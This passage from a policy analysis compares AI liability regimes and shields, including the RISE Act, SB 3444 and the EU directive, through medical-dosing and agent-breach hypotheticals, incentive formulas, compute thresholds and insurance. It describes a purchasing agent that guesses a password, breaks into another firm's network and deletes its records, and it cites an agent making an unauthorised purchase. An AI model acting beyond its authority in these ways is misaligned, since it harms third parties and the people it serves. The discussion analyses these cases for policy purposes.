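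SB 3444 would not change these figures, because one injury is far below its threshold. The Texas act, Colorado's replacement act and the enacted SB 813 do not change them either. Under the RISE Act, if both software firms had published their documents, the doctor's insurer would pay the whole $2 million. Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, a certificate for the tool would protect everyone except perhaps the doctor. If a court let the doctor use the certificate too, the patient and the patient's health insurer would bear the loss.

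Under the EU directive, the dosing company owes the patient full compensation and can then seek a contribution from the doctor's insurer. The frontier developer would probably pay nothing, because the missing range check was a flaw in the tool's design. Under the institute's product bill, the frontier developer counts as the manufacturer of the model and cannot use an indemnity to recover its $200,000, but the patient must prove that the model was defective. The patient could use the institute's catastrophe bill only if the developer's models had seriously injured at least 499 other people within the same twelve months, or had crossed another of the bill's thresholds.

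The AI LEAD Act has a gap when the dosing company is nearly broke. The clinic can leave the federal suit if "the developer" can pay any likely judgment. This tool has two developers, and the clinic would point to the rich one, which made the frontier model. If the judge agreed and the jury then found that the model was sound, the patient could collect only what the dosing company had left. She would still have a malpractice claim under state law if the doctor was careless.

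The designs differ more when the doctor was careful. Suppose the jury instead blames the dosing company for 75% of the loss and the developer for 25%. Under ordinary law, the dosing company pays $1.5 million and the developer pays $500,000. If the dosing company is bankrupt, the developer pays the full $2 million. The amount a frontier developer has to pay can therefore depend more on its customers' finances than on its own share of the blame. Under the RISE Act, the patient would recover nothing from the doctor, the dosing company or the developer.

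### The company breached by an agent

A retailer uses a purchasing agent that a small software company built on a frontier model. While searching for cheaper delivery, the agent guesses a password, enters a trucking company's network and deletes its schedules. The trucking company has no contract with the retailer, the software company or the model's developer. It spends $3 million rebuilding its records and loses $27 million in business.

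No terms of service bind the trucking company, but most of its loss is purely financial. Many states do not allow recovery for such loss in negligence or product liability cases, and courts disagree about whether deleted data is damaged property. In a state that applies this rule strictly, the company might recover at most the $3 million.

The trucking company could lose even that because of its weak password. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) counts five American jurisdictions where a claimant who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing: Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia. Twelve states reduce the award in proportion to the claimant's fault, however large. Another 33 do so only up to a limit, and in ten of those a claimant who is exactly half to blame recovers nothing.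 If a jury found the trucking company 10% at fault, its negligence claim would fail in Virginia, but in most other states it could recover 90% of whatever losses those states compensate.

Blaming the retailer may be difficult too. Haykel notes that in suits over self-driving cars, juries have often put much of the blame on a human driver who failed to step in. But nobody at the retailer was watching the agent, because the retailer bought it to work unsupervised. The trucking company would instead have to argue that the retailer was careless in giving the agent so much freedom.

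A company cannot sue under the AI LEAD Act, even though the Act's definition of harm includes financial injury, and the U.S. Senate text lets attorneys general recover compensation only "on behalf of individuals". A self-employed driver who lost $80,000 in the same attack could sue the developer in federal court, while the trucking company would have to rely on state law. The EU directive would not compensate either of them for lost business.

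The institute's product bill makes the developer, the software company and the retailer jointly liable if the model was defective and each contributed to the harm. However, it relies on the state's existing product liability law, which may still exclude the $27 million. The catastrophe bill would make the developer strictly liable for a breach that significantly disrupted a city's water supply, even if it cost only $30 million. But breaches of ordinary retailers and trucking companies would not count until their property damage passed $1 billion.

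Most of the shields would not affect the trucking company's claim, but for reasons that could easily change. SB 3444 would apply only if property damage reached $1 billion, which could happen if the same agent caused $30 million in property damage at each of 40 companies. The March 2025 version of SB 813 covered personal injury and property damage, so a certificate might have defeated the claim for the deleted records but not the claim for lost business, which state law is less likely to allow.

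The RISE Act would not apply to the retailer's agent, because no licensed professional was using it for a client. If an accountant had been using it to check a client's delivery bills, the developer could try to claim immunity, but it would first have to show that the break-in was an "error". A break-in is hardly a false or misleading answer, so the developer might have to argue that its agent had not behaved as promised, which the Act's definition also covers. A judge might not let the developer benefit from breaking its own promise.

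Under nearly every design, the trucking company, or its cyber insurer if it has one, would most likely bear most of the $30 million. The Hawley–Murphy bill and Trahan's draft on AI agents address this kind of victim more directly.

### When a developer buys a precaution

The way a law divides the cost of an accident also affects how much a developer spends on preventing one. Let *c* be the cost of a precaution, *p₀* the chance of harm without it, *p₁* the chance with it, *H* the size of the harm and *s* the share of that harm the developer expects to pay. If money is its only concern, the developer buys the precaution when

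*c* < (*p₀* − *p₁*) × *H* × *s*

When *s* is 100%, this is close to the test the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 for deciding whether someone had been careless.

A $2 million precaution that cuts the chance of a $500 million harm from 2% to 1% prevents an expected $5 million of harm, so it is worth buying from society's point of view. Whether the developer buys it depends on the law and the developer's finances.

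| Developer's position | What the precaution saves the developer | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for all the harm | $5 million | Yes |
| Expects to pay 30% | $1.5 million | No |
| Fully liable, but has only $50 million in assets | $0.5 million | No |
| Has earned a shield with a $0.3 million disclosure | Nothing | No |
| Can earn a shield only by taking the precaution | $10 million | Yes |

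The precaution is worth its price to a developer only if the developer expects to pay at least 40% of the harm. A fully liable firm needs at least $200 million in assets to reach that threshold. If victims can prove only half their claims, a developer might expect to pay 50% of the harm, but only 30% if customers reimburse it for 40% of what it pays. An indemnity from customers can therefore make a frontier model less safe even if every victim who wins a case collects in full.

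The developer spends $0.3 million on disclosure to avoid $10 million in expected liability, after which the precaution would only add to its costs. A shield that requires the precaution restores the incentive to take it, even for the developer that expected to pay only 30%, because it would spend $2 million to avoid $3 million. The firm with $50 million in assets still has no such incentive, because its expected liability is only $1 million.

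Requiring the precaution makes the model as safe as full liability would, but a 1% chance of harm remains. That remaining $5 million of expected harm falls on the developer under full liability and on the victims under the shield. The shielded developer also has no financial reason to do more than the law requires. If another $1 million would cut the chance of harm from 1% to 0.6%, preventing $2 million of expected harm, only a fully liable developer would spend it.

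The recklessness exceptions in the RISE Act and SB 3444 improve this somewhat. A jury might well find a developer reckless if it knew of a 2% chance of a $500 million disaster and refused to spend $2 million to halve that risk. But the exception works best against developers that have done the calculation, so it gives developers a reason not to calculate. Reputation and regulators' penalties may also persuade a developer to buy precautions that the formula wouldn't justify.

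### Where the law draws its lines

If a compute threshold is set too high, some developers face more liability than intended under a shield, and less than intended under a strict liability law. Under a shield, developers below the threshold get no protection and remain liable in the ordinary way. Under a strict liability law, people harmed by those developers cannot bring the easier strict liability claim.

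Evidence from Anthropic suggests that a threshold of 10^26 operations is now too high to identify the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to the LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figures include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. A commenter there points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10^26.

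SB 3444 covers only harm from a model that itself crossed the compute threshold or cost more than $100 million in computing, so many of Anthropic's Claude models might have fallen outside its shield. Coverage under the Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill depends instead on the developer's training runs. A single run above 10^26 operations would bring Anthropic's smaller models under the bill if they could cause a catastrophe. The institute prints that figure in brackets, which in model legislation usually means that each state may choose its own.

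Since June, Anthropic has recommended a safety-regulation threshold of 10^25 for large developers, rather than 10^26. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the 10^26 threshold had left an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The lower threshold may not suit a liability shield like SB 3444, even if it suits a safety law, because it would protect more developers from claims by disaster victims.

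Lawyers could also argue about which operations count. When the EU drafted its AI Act, the first stage of training used 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also use a lot of compute for later training and for generating artificial training data, and the rules often exclude this compute. Suppose a model's main training run takes 6 × 10^25 operations and generating its data takes another 5 × 10^25. The developer would count both, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26, if it wanted the Illinois shield, but only the main training run if victims sued it under the catastrophe bill. Developers usually keep these figures secret, so victims might need a court order to learn whether the bill applies.

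A cost threshold has similar problems. Computing gets cheaper, so $100 million buys a more powerful model each year, and a company that owns its chips can calculate its costs differently from one that rents them. Illinois's enacted law uses revenue to determine who must hire an auditor, and revenue is much easier to check. It is a reasonable guide to who can afford an annual audit, but a new company with little revenue may still have a dangerous model.

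Legislators care about capability, but it is hard to measure in a way a court could use. Kaplan's article discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A threshold based on loss alone would miss skills the model later gains from reinforcement learning. Under the catastrophe bill, the test is instead whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which a developer may find hard to judge when deciding whether to release it.

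The RISE Act draws its line based on who is using the AI. This works reasonably well when a doctor asks a question and reads the answer, but less well for agents. If an accountant's agent runs overnight and hires another company's agent to finish the job, a court would have to decide whether the accountant was still "using" the second agent.

Liability thresholds based on the size of the harm can reward the wrong behaviour. Under SB 3444, a merely careless developer that had met the conditions would owe nothing for a $1.1 billion disaster, but could owe $900 million if a better shutdown system had limited the damage to that amount. The developer would have a financial reason not to buy the system. The catastrophe bill has the opposite effect, because keeping the damage below $1 billion would free the developer from strict liability, and victims would then have to prove carelessness or a defect.

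### Denying the safe harbour to frontier models

Neither the RISE Act nor any version of SB 813 excludes frontier models, and SB 3444 covers only frontier models. A legislature could instead offer a safe harbour only for tools that do one well-defined job.

One reason to do so is that testing works better for such tools. An assessor can check a dosing tool against thousands of patients' records, but nobody can test every use of a general-purpose model. Haykel doubts that legislators should protect any developer while the science of making AI reliable is so immature. He cites OpenAI's agent Operator, which in February 2025 spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without permission. OpenAI had built safeguards against unauthorised purchases and had cleared the agent for limited release. Haykel also warns that an audit can become obsolete within weeks or months as capabilities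 advance. Both problems are worst for the newest general-purpose models, whose developers are also the most able to pay damages.

The main difficulty is that many single-purpose tools now run on general-purpose models. Suppose the dosing company qualifies for the safe harbour and the frontier developer does not. The patient cannot sue the dosing company, so she sues the developer and wins $2 million. The developer then recovers the money from the dosing company under the indemnity in their licence, so the small company pays despite its immunity. The statute could void such indemnities, but then the developer may refuse to supply medical software companies, as DuPont refused to supply implant manufacturers.

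Excluding frontier developers would also remove their incentive to publish documents or hire auditors in return for protection. This objection is weaker because a legislature can require both, as Illinois has done for the largest developers. The exclusion makes most sense for a shield like SB 3444, which covered catastrophes that a small tool could rarely cause alone. It makes less sense for the RISE Act unless Congress also deals with indemnities.

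Haykel, citing Weil, describes a different limit, under which a certified developer would be immune only from claims by parties that had a contract with it. The dosing company would lose its claim against the developer, but the patient and the trucking company, which have no contract with the developer, would keep theirs. The limit treats customers differently because they chose to use the model and can negotiate its price. The developer could still get an indemnity from the dosing company, so the rule protects victims better than it protects small firms.

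Haykel also suggests capping damages for certified developers, which he says would preserve some deterrence. The amount of deterrence depends on the cap. With a $100 million cap, the $2 million precaution would save the developer only $1 million, so the developer would not buy it. The developer would buy it only if the cap were above $200 million.

### Who can best prevent harm

Economists often argue that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Haykel thinks this is often the developer, because it controls the design, the training data and the safeguards, while users usually lack the expertise and have little control. Senator Lummis's office argues the opposite for professionals, saying they must "verify the system's outputs".

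Different firms can take different precautions. The dosing company could add a range check for a few thousand dollars, but the frontier developer could not add one without knowing what the tool was for. Only the developer can retrain a model that guesses passwords, though the retailer could have limited what its agent was allowed to do, and the trucking company could have chosen a better password. A law that puts the whole cost on one firm weakens the others' reasons to be careful. Dividing the cost by fault gives each firm a reason to be careful, but the victim then has to prove which company did what, without being able to see inside any of them.

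Haykel would ease that problem with a rebuttable presumption against the developer. A victim would have to show that an agent's departure from published reliability methods or industry best practice caused her injury. The developer would then have to show that it had followed the applicable standards or, if none existed, that it had kept reasonable safeguards in place. What developers published about their methods would help victims sue them, which is the opposite of how the RISE Act uses disclosure.

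Ramakrishnan doubts that liability is enough under any of these rules. Society relies on frontier developers to discover the risks of their own models, and he argues that the threat of lawsuits can discourage them from looking for those risks. He wants government or credibly neutral experts to check that developers are investigating and reducing them. Such checks would help where the incentive formula fails, because an inspector can require a precaution from a company with too little money to be deterred by a judgment.

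### What uncertainty costs

Defenders of shields worry most about unpredictable lawsuits. Dean Ball warns in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that tort liability could bring the software industry's dynamism "to a dramatic halt". He writes that software has long had an implicit "liability wall", partly because lawyers struggle to define reasonable care in writing it. Kevin Frazier, as summarised by Weil, who disagrees with him, thinks it is too early to rely on existing tort law because the norms of AI development are still new.

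Haykel answers that the wall depended on software rarely doing direct harm, whereas developers build agents to act in the world. He also argues that the lack of settled norms counts against the shields, because a legislature cannot know what it is getting in return for immunity if nobody agrees on what a good model card or audit contains. This seems the stronger use of the point, because a developer that faces an unclear standard can still spend more on safety or delay a release, while a patient who has lost her claim can do nothing.

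Uncertainty is still costly, especially for small firms. A dosing company with $2 million in revenue might close after spending $500,000 to defend a suit it would have won. Immunity would reduce that cost, but so would early dismissal of weak claims, a clear safety standard or a high cap on damages. Each of these alternatives would make suits more predictable and leave most injured people with a claim.

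### Whether anyone will insure the risk

Insurance can fix the problem of the firm with $50 million in assets. If the law required the firm to carry $500 million of cover, an insurer charging exactly the expected loss would set the premium at $10 million without the precaution and $5 million with it. The firm would then spend $2 million on the precaution to save $5 million in premiums. This works only if the insurer can check that the firm has taken the precaution and adjusts the premium accordingly.

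In comments on a draft state report (*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*), Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance without liability probably will not make companies bear the costs they cause. A developer with immunity has no damages to insure against, so it has little reason to buy a policy or accept an insurer's safety conditions. Insurance is therefore a poor substitute for liability, although it can make liability more effective.

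Some insurers have been trying to avoid covering harm from AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses excluding harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, had drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional services. The reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for the performance of some AI products since 2018, so AI is not uninsurable, but a firm cannot assume that its ordinary policy will pay.

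The exclusions matter most where a shield leaves only one defendant. The RISE Act relies on the doctor's insurer to pay the patient. If the doctor's policy excluded injuries involving AI, the patient could win $2 million from a careless doctor but collect only what the doctor owned. A frontier developer can pay many claims from its own funds, but the dosing company and the retailer's software supplier probably cannot. Their victims would have to turn to the developer, so a shield for the developer would harm those victims more.

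Insurers have good reason to be cautious because, as Haykel notes, they lack data on how often AI agents cause harm and how much it costs, and the harm varies far more than that from car accidents or oil spills. He suggests a federal programme for reporting incidents, and trial compensation schemes in narrow fields. One might cover unauthorised payments by financial agents, where the loss is easy to measure. He warns that if such schemes are voluntary, the safest developers may stay out to avoid paying for the others.

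He also suggests making immunity conditional on both an outside audit and membership of a compensation scheme. In the clinic case where the doctor was careful, the patient could then claim from the scheme's fund. The trucking company could claim only if the scheme covered financial loss, and a legislature would have to decide whether developers should pay for every hour of business that an agent interrupts.
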